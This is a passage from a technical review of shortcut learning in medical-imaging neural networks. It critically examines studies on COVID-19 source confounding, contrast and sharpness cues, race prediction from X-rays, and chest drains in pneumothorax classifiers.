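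The team also trained networks to identify each image's source. All scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of positive results that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases the network catches). The source scores are averages for the Cohen and RSNA images.

| Network | COVID-19, whole image | COVID-19, lungs only | Source, whole image | Source, lungs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
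| VGG16 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Teixeira and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on whole images used the words "AP Portable", which are printed on many bedside radiographs. The networks' heatmaps often highlighted the top corners, where these words usually appear. But the lower COVID-19 scores after retraining on the lungs alone show only that something outside the lungs had helped the networks.

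Scores for identifying an image's source fell too, but the lungs still revealed it. The paper emphasises the F1 of 0.91 for RSNA images, but a network that labelled every image "RSNA" would score 0.84, because RSNA supplied 386 of the 536 test images. The result for Cohen's images is better evidence, because that network would score zero on them and the best trained network reached 0.65. Some of that 0.65 may reflect disease, since most of Cohen's images showed COVID-19 and none of the RSNA images did. The team acknowledges that it couldn't separate the effects of source and disease.

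Teixeira and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on COVID-19 images from one source could detect the disease in images from another, using only the lungs. The F1 was 0.77 on one half of the data and 0.70 on the other, and the AUC reached 0.9. They conclude that the network was identifying COVID-19 and not the source. The test can't show that, because each half contained 1,000 RSNA images. A network that called RSNA images negative and everything else positive would have an F1 of 0.84 on one half and 0.90 on the other, higher than the real networks.

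In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) found no drop in sensitivity when they removed everything outside the lungs. They used COVIDx, a public dataset built for one of the first COVID-19 detectors. In their version, all the negative images came from RSNA and all the positive ones from five other repositories. Four networks trained on whole images caught 83% of the COVID-19 cases on average. When the team retrained them on images with every pixel outside the lungs set to zero, the average was still 83%, and precision stayed at or above 0.95. On Spanish images, where guessing would give a precision of 0.50, none of the networks exceeded 0.63 with or without the background.

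Dhont and colleagues' saliency maps often highlighted places where text and symbols appear, so the maps alone would have suggested that cropping would fix the bias. They instead attribute the bias to differences in overall pixel values, such as contrast and noise, a conclusion they reached by elimination, without varying contrast or noise. The networks trained on whole images may still have used the text.

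In another test, on whole images, the team trained networks on positives from COVIDx and negatives from Spain, then tested them on positives from Spain and negatives from COVIDx. The networks caught only 4% to 8% of the COVID-19 cases, which shows how much the source mattered.

Disease could still explain some of what networks detect inside the lungs. Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022) largely avoided this problem in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification* by using only images that showed COVID-19, drawn from several collections. They fitted a simple classifier to predict each image's collection from the features of a network trained on everyday photographs, and it scored an AUC of 0.97. They then masked everything but the lungs and equalized the histograms, which redistributes each image's shades of grey so that all images use the range from dark to light in much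 the same way. The classifier still scored 0.91. Every patient had the disease, so its presence can't explain the score, although its severity might.

Trivedi and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the number of pixels at each shade of grey. On the whole COVIDx dataset, it predicted the source with an AUC of 0.75 before processing and 0.57 after. The network features still gave an AUC of 0.84 after processing. Equalization therefore removed most of the information about the source from the overall mix of greys, but the pattern of those greys still predicted the source.

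### Does segmentation help at other hospitals?

A detector may work better with some of its shortcuts removed, even if others remain. Bassi and Attux (2022) tested this in *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*. They trained on Cohen's COVID-19 images, excluding those from Hannover Medical School, and on normal and pneumonia images mostly from the NIH. Their external test set had 50 COVID-19 images from Hannover and 50 normal and 50 pneumonia images from Stanford's CheXpert.

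The network with segmentation classified 118 of the 150 images correctly (78.7%, AUC 0.917), and the one without it classified 111 correctly (74%, AUC 0.906). Bassi and Attux conclude that segmentation improves generalization, but the difference is seven images, and the 95% intervals for accuracy, 69.5–82.6% and 64.6–78.6%, overlap widely.

The test set also shares a fault with the training data. Every COVID-19 image came from one German hospital and every other image from Stanford, so the score still can't show whether a network is detecting the disease or the source. Further images from the same two hospitals were used to choose which version of each network to keep, so the test is not fully external.

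Rahman and colleagues had found that segmentation lowered accuracy by about 1%. Bassi and Attux attribute the disagreement to the test images. Rahman and colleagues tested on images from their training sources, where shortcuts still work, so removing some of them would lower the score. This explanation fits Teixeira and colleagues' results. It also means that a lower internal score after segmentation is no reason to abandon segmentation.

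Bassi and Attux have some evidence that their segmented network responded to disease. They ran it on three radiographs of a 72-year-old man whose COVID-19 was getting worse. As radiologists' severity scores rose, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from below 40% to 65.9% and then 73.5%. The images presumably came from the same source, so a change of source wouldn't explain the increase. But this is a single patient, and all three radiographs were in the training data.

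*Improving Classification Model Performance on Chest X-Rays through Lung Segmentation* (2022) also claims that segmentation improves generalization, and reports 0.946 accuracy in separating abnormal images from normal ones. That accuracy is from COVIDx, where a high score is weak evidence of performance at other hospitals.

Trivedi and colleagues had a larger external set, with more than 31,000 radiographs from Chinese hospitals. Masking and equalizing the images raised the AUC on this set by 0.03 to 0.10, depending on which pretrained network supplied the features. The gain was larger, 0.08 to 0.13, when they left the images unaltered and trained the classifier to discard information about the source, much as Janizek and colleagues had done with projection. With features from a network pretrained on everyday photographs, for example, the AUC was 0.64 with ordinary training, 0.67 with masking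 and equalization, and 0.73 with training to discard source information.

DeGrave and colleagues had warned that such training fails when source and label match perfectly, and they matched almost perfectly in COVIDx. RSNA supplied none of the 421 COVID-19 images and all but 28 of the 14,891 others. The scores are averages over three classes, so some of the gain may come from separating normal lungs from ordinary pneumonia, both mostly from RSNA. Even the best AUC, 0.73, is modest.

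### Training a network to ignore the background

Segmentation removes the background from the input. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, instead gave networks the whole image and trained them to ignore the area outside a mask. They tested detection of an enlarged heart and of pneumonia, not COVID-19, but they could control the shortcut exactly.

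The first task mixed images from the NIH and from PadChest, a Spanish collection. In training, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from PadChest, and in testing 90% came from the NIH. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. The second task linked pneumonia to projection in the same way and reversed the link in testing. Its masks were boxes that marked the pneumonia.

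One of their methods, ActDiff, processes each image x twice, once whole and once with the pixels outside the mask shuffled at random. (Shuffling avoids the black area that ordinary masking introduces.) It then adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = L(prediction, label) + λ · ‖h(x_masked) − h(x)‖

h is the network's internal features and λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the background has no effect on the features. A second method, GradMask, penalises saliency outside the mask. The simplest method trains on the shuffled images and tests on whole ones. The AUCs below are averages over ten training runs.

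| Training | Heart, link to site reversed | Heart, no link | Pneumonia, link to projection reversed | Pneumonia, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

The ordinary pneumonia network scored 0.20, far below chance, when the link between projection and pneumonia was reversed, so it had mostly learned the projection. ActDiff raised the score to 0.68. On the heart task, the best method recovered only 0.07 of the 0.23 that the ordinary network had lost. When there was no shortcut, ActDiff made both networks considerably worse.

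The team also measured the overlap between each network's saliency map and the mask, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If networks generalize badly because they rely on the wrong parts of the image, this overlap should rise with the AUC. It did for artificial images in which the shortcut was a small box in a corner, but not for the radiographs. With the most principled of the three mapping methods, ActDiff's overlap on the pneumonia task fell from 0.05 to 0.02 as the AUC rose by 0.48. GradMask had the best overlap but scored no better than chance.

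Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always be confined to one part of the image, and note that their methods can't remove a confounder inside the mask. The training sets were small, at 5,542 and 2,696 images, and the reversed correlations were much stronger than most that a hospital would encounter. Still, X-ray projection is a good example of a cue that masking can't remove, because it also changes how the lungs look.

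### Building a detective for contrast and sharpness

Zhang and colleagues proposed contrast and sharpness as shortcuts that may remain after the markers are cropped out. Contrast is the difference between the light and dark parts of an image, and sharpness is how abruptly one gives way to the other. Both depend on the X-ray machine, its settings and the manufacturer's processing software. Zhang and colleagues call these shortcuts *intrinsic* because they lie in the same pixels as the disease. A marker can be cropped out without touching the lungs, but radiologists recognise pneumonia by changes in tone and texture, so a method that removed all differences in contrast would also remove the signs of pneumonia.

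Their test for these shortcuts is a "shortcut detective", a network trained only on normal radiographs. The team randomly split 46,894 normal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR into two equal groups, changed the sharpness of every image in one group, and trained a network to tell the groups apart. The random split leaves no other systematic difference, so the network can succeed only by detecting sharpness. They trained a second kind of detective for contrast in the same way.

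Each detective then had to pass two tests on radiographs from Henry Ford Health, a hospital system in Michigan. The images with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals over the same eight months, so the team expected no difference in contrast or sharpness between the two groups. In the first test, the detective had to score an AUC close to 0.5, meaning it could not distinguish the groups, because a detective that could tell them apart might be reacting to the disease. For the second test, the team altered the sharpness or contrast of one group in the same images, and the detective had to separate the groups almost perfectly.

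Five network designs passed both tests. In the first, the sharpness detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.56 and the contrast detectors between 0.47 and 0.49. In the second, all the detectors scored 1.00 when the altered images were the positive class and 0.00 when they were the negative class, which is equally perfect with the labels reversed.

The team then ran the detectives on four other collections, COVIDx and three that medical professionals had curated. Those three came from the University of Wisconsin, 11 hospitals in the Valencia region, and the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), which pools images from many American institutions. Finally, the team trained two ordinary COVID-19 models on sets of similar size, one on COVIDx and one on the Henry Ford images. The detectives in the table use the DenseNet design.

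| Collection | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective | Disease model from COVIDx | Disease model from Henry Ford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 (internal) | – |
| Henry Ford | 0.56 | 0.48 | – | 0.78 (internal) |
| Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Valencia | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The sharpness detector, which had no information about COVID-19, ranked a random positive COVIDx image above a random negative one 84% of the time. The disease model trained on COVIDx scored perfectly on its own test images but did little better than guessing on images from elsewhere. The Henry Ford model scored much lower on its own test images but maintained that score at the other hospitals.

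Zhang and colleagues took their Valencia positives and negatives from the same hospitals and the same months, and the detectors found little. DeGrave and colleagues also used images from that region, but took the positives and negatives from separate collections.

### What a detective can't establish

A detective can find a cue in the data, but it can't show that a given disease model uses that cue. To test this, the team could have sharpened or blurred test images and recorded how the COVIDx model's output changed, as DeGrave and colleagues did with colour in skin-lesion photographs. They could also have matched sharpness and contrast across the COVIDx images and retrained the model. The paper reports neither experiment and leaves remedies to future work.

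The two disease models don't settle the matter either, because their training sets differ in much more than contrast and sharpness. The COVIDx model was trained on whole radiographs from many sources, including markers, borders and lettering. The Henry Ford positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and dates, and a laboratory test determined both labels. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap between 0.57–0.61 and 0.75–0.79. The comparison is good evidence for collecting both classes at the same hospitals, but much weaker evidence that contrast and sharpness caused the failure.

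Zhang and colleagues tested only contrast and sharpness and say that other shortcuts may exist. They suggest that these two could also explain the shortcuts Teixeira and colleagues found in segmented lungs. That is plausible, but their scores come from whole radiographs, so they don't show how much of the difference lies inside the lungs.

The tests also have weaknesses. The second uses the same alteration that the detective model was trained on, so it doesn't show whether the model would detect a fainter difference or one made by different processing software. The first has no stated threshold for passing. The paper counts a collection as suspect if the detective model's AUC differs significantly from 0.5, yet it clears the Valencia images at 0.56 for contrast, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.57. A deviation that small may well be harmless, but the detective models can't show whether it is.

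A harder problem is that the first test may have been too easy. The Henry Ford labels came from laboratory tests, as in Valencia, while many COVIDx positives come from Cohen's collection and probably show more visible disease. A detector that ignores mild pneumonia might still respond to severe pneumonia, which changes the contrast of the lungs. Some of the 0.81 for contrast could therefore be due to disease. The 0.84 for sharpness is harder to explain this way, particularly because shrinking and compressing a radiograph for publication can change its sharpness.

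### Standardising the pixels

The first remedy Zhang and colleagues suggested was to standardize contrast and sharpness without disturbing the signs of disease. Selby and colleagues built part of this into their quality-control software, which they developed on images from the United Kingdom and Spain. The software removes lettering and converts pixel values with a look-up table, which assigns a shade of grey to each stored value. This conversion made brightness and related measures more alike across manufacturers. The software also flags images with extreme sharpness or low contrast. The projection test described earlier did not include a disease detector, so it is unknown how much the standardized greys would help one.

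Other work has continued to focus on the background. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* tests ISNet, a network designed to prevent background shortcuts in COVID-19 collections that mix sources. Even if ISNet ignored the background completely, it could still use a difference in sharpness within the lungs. *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary* (2026) still treats the value of lung segmentation as an open question and checks it with Grad-CAM, a saliency method. A network that relied on the contrast of the lungs could also produce a Grad-CAM map centred on them, so such a map would not rule out a shortcut.

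## 2021–2024: Race and diet predicted from X-rays with no artifact to point to

Contrast and sharpness have no fixed place in an image, but researchers can name them and vary them. In two other studies, researchers tested a series of cues that might explain their networks' predictions, and each explained little or nothing. The networks in one study predicted patients' race from X-rays and CT scans, and those in the other predicted from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer.

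### Race from nine collections of images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained ordinary neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally assume nobody can do. The team's longer preprint, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), *Reading Race*, gives many of the detailed results. The team used nine collections of images, three of which held about 680,000 chest radiographs in total. They left out Hispanic patients, whom the collections recorded inconsistently, and groups too small to analyse.

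The table shows the AUCs for distinguishing Black patients from the others on chest radiographs.

| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| CheXpert | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

The scores barely fell at other hospitals, unlike those of the COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues replicated. A cue found at only one hospital, such as its style of metal token, could not have produced this pattern. Networks trained on hand X-rays, neck X-rays, mammograms and chest CT scored between 0.81 and 0.96 on their own collections.

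### The recorded explanations

The team then tested differences between racial groups that might show up in an image. For some, they predicted race from the patient's records alone. For others, they kept the image but removed the suspected cue or held it constant.

| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age alone | 0.61 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
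| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Images of patients in a single weight band | 0.92–0.99 |
| Images labelled "no finding" | 0.91–0.95 |
| Images with the brightest pixels flattened, to hide bone density | 0.95–0.96 |
| Images, after training with diseases equally common in each group | 0.75 |

Most of these results are evidence against the proposed explanation. Body size predicts race only slightly better than chance, and networks predicted race as well within one weight band as across all of them. The bone-density test is less conclusive because the team could not check whether some bone remained visible after the flattening.

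The last row is harder to dismiss. The score fell to 0.75, a much larger drop than in any other test of this kind, and the paper's main text doesn't discuss it. Making diseases equally common usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set could explain some of the drop. The "no finding" result is also evidence against disease as the cue, since networks recognised race just as well in radiographs without any recorded abnormality. Still, the abstract's statement that the ability is "not due to proxies" is stronger than this row supports.

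### Filtering by spatial frequency

To find out what kind of detail carried the information, the team filtered the images by *spatial frequency*. Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Slow waves, which cross the picture only a few times, give the broad shading, such as dark lungs beside a pale heart, and fast waves give edges and fine texture. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave and arranges the results with the slowest at the centre.

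The team drew a circle of diameter *d* around that centre. A low-pass filter sets everything outside the circle to zero and leaves a blurred image. A high-pass filter sets everything inside to zero and leaves only fine detail. The team then converted the filtered results back into pictures and trained a new network on them.

With low-pass filtering, the scores stayed high until the filter diameter fell to about 10, when the images were severely blurred. With high-pass filtering, they stayed high up to a diameter of about 100, although the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

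The preprint also reports two filters that work on a ring between two diameters. One keeps only the ring and the other removes it. The AUCs here are for White patients.

| Ring (diameters) | Only this ring kept | Only this ring removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10–25 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25–50 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50–75 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 75–100 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100–125 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 125–150 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
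| 10–150 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Networks could predict fairly well from almost any narrow ring, and they did not need any particular one. The team trained a new network each time, so the results show what information the images contain, not what the original network used.

The filtering results also don't show that the cue is spread across the image. A small object with sharp edges contains waves of every frequency, so a metal token that perfectly predicted race could remain detectable after any of these filters. Ruling that out requires testing where in the image the cue is.

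### Looking for a place in the image

For that test, the team divided each MIMIC radiograph into nine squares. When they blacked out any one square and trained a new network, the AUC for White patients was 0.90 or 0.91, so a marker in one corner was not necessary. When they kept only one square and enlarged it, the AUC was 0.87 or 0.88 on the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 on the middle row, and 0.75, 0.60 and 0.75 on the bottom row. The top middle square, away from the corners where markers usually sit, gave 0.88. The published paper's claim that one ninth of the image was mostly enough to match the whole is roughly true of the top row and clearly untrue of the bottom one.

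Saliency maps were no help. Radiologists who looked through them found no region that the networks consistently highlighted.

Another test took a network trained on whole radiographs and, without retraining it, gave it only part of each image. It scored between 0.68 and 0.74 for the three racial groups when given only the lungs, and between 0.85 and 0.87 when given only the rest of the image, compared with 0.93 or 0.94 on whole images. Some of the drop may come from the blacked-out areas, which were unfamiliar to the network. Even so, it predicted race better from the part of the image that lung segmentation removes than from the part it keeps.

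The networks also worked even at very low resolution. Those trained on images 160 pixels wide scored above 0.95, and those trained on images of 4 by 4 pixels still scored between 0.63 and 0.66.

### Windowing, field of view and projection

Gichoya and colleagues gave two reasons for doubting that acquisition differences could explain the result. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital site still recognised race. The team also argued that staff imaged everyone in MIMIC and CheXpert in the same locations with the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

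The second reason is weak. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 60.5% of MIMIC's frontal radiographs are portable AP images and describes the patients as mostly intensive-care and emergency admissions. The other images were taken with a different procedure. If racial groups differ in how often they arrive through the emergency department, the procedure used will carry some information about race.

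Lotter (2024) varied acquisition and processing settings such as windowing and field of view in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*. Windowing sets brightness and contrast by determining which stored pixel values the software stretches between black and white. Field of view is how much of the body the image shows. Changing the window on a radiograph doesn't change the patient, so a shift in the predicted race shows that the network responds to the window.

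The settings did influence the predictions. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) describe the view (the direction from which the radiograph was taken) as a major contributor in Lotter's results, and they therefore excluded side-on radiographs from their own data.

A cue can influence a network's output without explaining its AUC, as the ink and scale-bar experiments on moles showed. To find out how much of an AUC of 0.97 depends on settings, researchers would have to match racial groups on those settings and measure the AUC again. Results from the single-machine networks suggest that much of it would remain, though images from one machine can still differ in framing and processing.

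*RadDiff* (2026) gives more weight to acquisition. It presents software that compares two sets of radiographs and describes the differences in words. When applied to images of White and Asian patients, the software found mainly procedural and contextual differences and few anatomical ones, and the paper concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive the recognition of race. But the software compared images, so its results don't show which differences a race-predicting network uses. It can also report only differences that can be put into words, so it might miss a faint difference in tone across the whole image.

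### Underdiagnosis and the shared threshold

Lotter also looked at underdiagnosis as a harm to patients. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues defined underdiagnosis as falsely declaring a sick patient healthy, and found that disease classifiers did this more often to some groups, including Black patients.

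A gap of this kind can arise even if the classifier doesn't use race. As an invented example, suppose a classifier gives higher scores to AP images, and at the hospital's chosen threshold it misses 10% of sick patients with AP images and 30% of those with PA images. If 80% of the sick patients in one group have AP images, the classifier misses 14% of them. If only half of the sick patients in another group do, it misses 20%. Lowering the threshold for PA images until the AP and PA miss rates match would remove the gap without anyone needing to know a patient's race.

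Lotter reports that correcting for acquisition factors reduced the underdiagnosis gap, so these factors are a practical target for developers even if they explain only part of how a network recognises race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, a 2026 study of 117 chest X-ray models, places the problem at that threshold, as in the invented example. It also compares racial groups within each hospital, so that differences between hospitals aren't mistaken for differences between races.

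Sutariya and Petersen, citing Glocker and colleagues, add that such gaps tend to disappear after researchers control for age, sex and the mix of diseases. So image acquisition may be one of several overlapping reasons for a gap.

### What a setting can stand for

These causes are hard to sort into "technical" and "biological" because a setting is rarely only technical. Larger patients need a stronger exposure and fill more of the frame, so field of view can depend on the patient's build as well as on the technician. Projection also reflects illness and place of care. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) found that in the NIH collection the odds of a label for consolidation, a dense patch in the lung, were more than three times higher in AP images. It suggests that both the technique and the patients' illnesses contribute. Correcting for projection therefore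 also corrects for some of the illness. Badgeley and colleagues ran into this difficulty when matching on symptoms also evened out differences in scanners.

X-ray settings can also vary by race because of staff custom. According to *Equity, diversity, and inclusion* (2026), X-ray staff in the United States routinely gave Black patients higher doses, on the false belief that they had denser bones and thicker skin, until the practice was exposed and abandoned in 1968. The MIMIC images date from 2011 to 2016, so this practice can't explain the recent results, but it shows that the way staff treat patients can be enough to create detectable differences between images.

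Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, and note that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. There may therefore be no single anatomical sign of race. A network can still predict the race label from whatever correlates with it in a given country and decade, including illness, access to care and body size.

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, tested that idea on heart ultrasound videos. Their networks predicted sex well (AUC 0.85 at an outside hospital) but race only moderately (0.63 to 0.71). They then built training sets in which sex was linked to race to varying degrees, from an equal share of men among White and non-White patients to a set where every White patient was a man and every non-White patient a woman. They did the same with age. As the link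 grew stronger, the AUC for race rose from 0.53 to 0.85, about the same as for sex or age itself.

At the extreme of the experiment, "White" and "male" are the same label, so the network is simply a sex classifier. The experiment is good evidence that a confounder can produce a race prediction, but it doesn't show that confounders produced the 0.97 on chest radiographs. Age, sex, disease and body size together reached only 0.65 on those images, and Duffy and colleagues say they can't extend their finding to other kinds of image.

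### Does a disease classifier use race?

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, which leaves open whether a network trained to find disease also picks up race. In the preprint, they took a DenseNet-121 trained on MIMIC disease labels, froze its internal features and trained a new final layer to predict race from them. It scored 0.86 for Black patients. They got similar results with a network trained to recognise individual patients, but that test proves little, because recognising a patient requires earlier images of the same person, and the new layer could have learned each person's race from those. The published paper's table of experiments lists neither test.

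Sutariya and Petersen ran the disease test again on MIMIC, also with a DenseNet-121, and got 0.639. Their set-up differed in that they used only frontal images, kept one per patient, included Hispanic patients as a fourth group, and tested on images in which each disease was equally common in every group. The drop can't be attributed to any one of these differences, but together they removed most of what had looked like information about race. They also cite Glocker and colleagues' finding that single-disease models encode race about as much as a network trained only on everyday photographs.

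They then tried three ways to remove the remainder: blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, cropping to a box around the lungs, and evening out the contrast in small tiles, a method called CLAHE. They trained on MIMIC and tested externally on CheXpert.

| Processing | Race AUC, MIMIC | Race AUC, CheXpert | Disease AUC, CheXpert | Disease AUC gap between racial groups, CheXpert |
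|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Lung masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Lung cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which lowered the race score on CheXpert with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. Cropping did not lower the score on MIMIC, where the gap between racial groups was slightly larger with cropping (0.035) than without it (0.033). Lung masking lowered the race score most but did not change the external gap. In these experiments, the amount of race information in a network poorly predicted how unequally it performed, much as Brown and colleagues found with age.

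### Beans and beer

Race plausibly leaves traces in a hospital's images, but Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose labels that nobody would expect to do so. They trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease, to predict whether participants abstained from refried beans or from beer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) describes the accuracy for beans as moderate and notes that spurious saliency maps accompanied the predictions.

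*AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from Dartmouth Health, where Hill and Schilling work, lists differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers among the cues. The networks could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. Removing these cues was "only marginally successful", because the networks then relied on other patterns. Hill says that a network prevented from learning one element learns another it had previously ignored. Li and colleagues found much the same with pictures of cars.

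A weak cue can produce moderate accuracy. If 60% of participants at one site avoided beer, compared with 40% at another site of the same size, a model that recognised only the site would predict beer avoidance with an AUC of 0.60. Regional differences of that size would be unremarkable.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* may go too far in saying that predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays should have been impossible for a model with real understanding. A knee X-ray can show a good deal about a person's age, sex and weight, and drinking habits vary with all three, so some of the prediction could be based on real anatomy. It would still not be evidence that beer changes the knee, which is the kind of claim Hill and colleagues were warning researchers about.

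*Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), a separate conference paper by the same group, had recommended preparing X-ray images more carefully. The results for beans and beer suggest that this helps only a little when so many cues can replace one another.

### One cue everywhere, or many weak ones

"No artifact" could mean that a single cue, such as tone, runs through the whole image. It could also mean that the network combines many cues, each too weak to notice. In the second case, testing cues one at a time will fail to explain the prediction, even if every cue tested contributes to it.

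A simple calculation shows why. Assume that the cues are independent and that each follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. If each cue alone gives an AUC of *a*, then *n* of them together give

AUC = Φ(√n · Φ⁻¹(a))

Here Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse.

| AUC of each cue alone | Cues needed for an AUC of 0.97 | AUC after removing one cue |
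|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 224 | 0.970 |
| 0.60 | 55 | 0.969 |
| 0.65 | 24 | 0.968 |

Real cues overlap, so a network would need more of them than if they were independent. Gichoya and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.55 to 0.61 when predicting race from body size, breast density or disease alone, but these low scores don't rule the variables out as contributors. Their test of several variables together was a better one, and its AUC of 0.65 leaves most of the effect to factors that nobody recorded.

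There is some evidence for a single global cue too. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether race can be identified from the number of pixels at each shade of grey, without shapes or positions. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary, these counts are enough. Such a cue would survive the removal of any square from the image. Gichoya and colleagues could not predict race from the average brightness of different tissues (AUC 0.50), so the information would have to lie in the finer distribution of greys.

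Even if the cue were the number of pixels at each grey level, it would be unclear whether to call it an artifact, because those counts depend on windowing and the machine's processing but also on how much of the picture is lung, fat or bone. And CLAHE, which rearranges the greys throughout the image, left Sutariya and Petersen's race scores unchanged.

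## 2017–2026: Chest drains in collapsed-lung classifiers

Classifiers that detect a collapsed lung are suspected of relying on chest drains, which are easy to see in the image and predict the label because they are used to treat the condition. In the work on race, by contrast, researchers had strong predictions but no artifact to explain them.

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung shrinks away from the wall. It can be fatal. *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features* notes that the American College of Radiology lists it among the findings that clinicians should hear about within minutes. Doctors leave some cases to heal under observation. *Deep learning detection and quantification of pneumothorax* explains that they treat others by drawing the air out with a needle or inserting a chest drain,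 a tube that relieves the pressure. Staff then take more radiographs to see whether the lung has expanded again. A hospital's archive therefore holds many images of patients whom doctors have already treated for pneumothorax, and the reports on those images often still mention it.

Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide, examined the NIH radiographs by eye and posted a review of their labels on his blog in December 2017. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* reprints a panel of images labelled as atelectasis (airless lung tissue), with wrong labels boxed in red and doubtful ones in orange. The review became a paper, *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019). According to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), the problems he documented include positive labels on images taken after treatment.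 This finding about the data did not show whether any model used the drains.

### The cases a model missed

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined Zech's public reproduction of CheXNet in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, a 2019 preprint published at a conference in 2020. A radiologist reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives, and many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then checked the pneumothoraces in the test set for drains and found that 80% had one.

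| Pneumothorax images | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.87 | – |

According to the paper, an untreated pneumothorax is life-threatening, while a treated one is usually benign. The overall score mostly reflected patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed, and the model did worst on untreated patients, who still needed a diagnosis.

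The precision figures probably exaggerate the difference. If the same false alarms count against both groups, the group with four times as many true cases will have higher precision even if the model finds the same share of cases in both. A precision of 0.60 in the smaller group would become 0.86 in the larger one. The AUCs are also slightly inconsistent. If both groups are compared with the same images of patients without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC is the average of the two, weighted by group size. With drains in 80% of cases, that gives 0.91, not 0.87, though neither problem reverses the gap.

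The team also checked whether software could have found the subgroup without a radiologist. They clustered the positive test images by the similarity of the network's internal features, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster.

### What else differs between treated and untreated patients

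A subgroup gap alone can't establish that the model detects drains instead of collapsed lungs, which is how this result is usually summarized. Two other experiments in the same paper show why.

The Adelaide hip-fracture network, whose AUC of 0.99 had held up after Badgeley and colleagues' matching, caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. On a collection of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, a network's AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues attribute the shortfall to subtle signs and poor labels. Only 60% of the joint-disease cases were labelled "abnormal". Both gaps can be explained without a shortcut.

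Pneumothoraces without drains could be harder to detect for similar reasons. Doctors tend to leave small ones undrained, and size strongly affects detection. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* cites a model that found 100% of the large pneumothoraces and 39% of the small ones. But a drain also removes air, so less of it may be visible in a treated patient. Patients with drains are also more likely to be in bed, so their radiographs will more often be AP. A drain also gives the radiologist a reason to mention the pneumothorax in the report, which makes the label more reliable.

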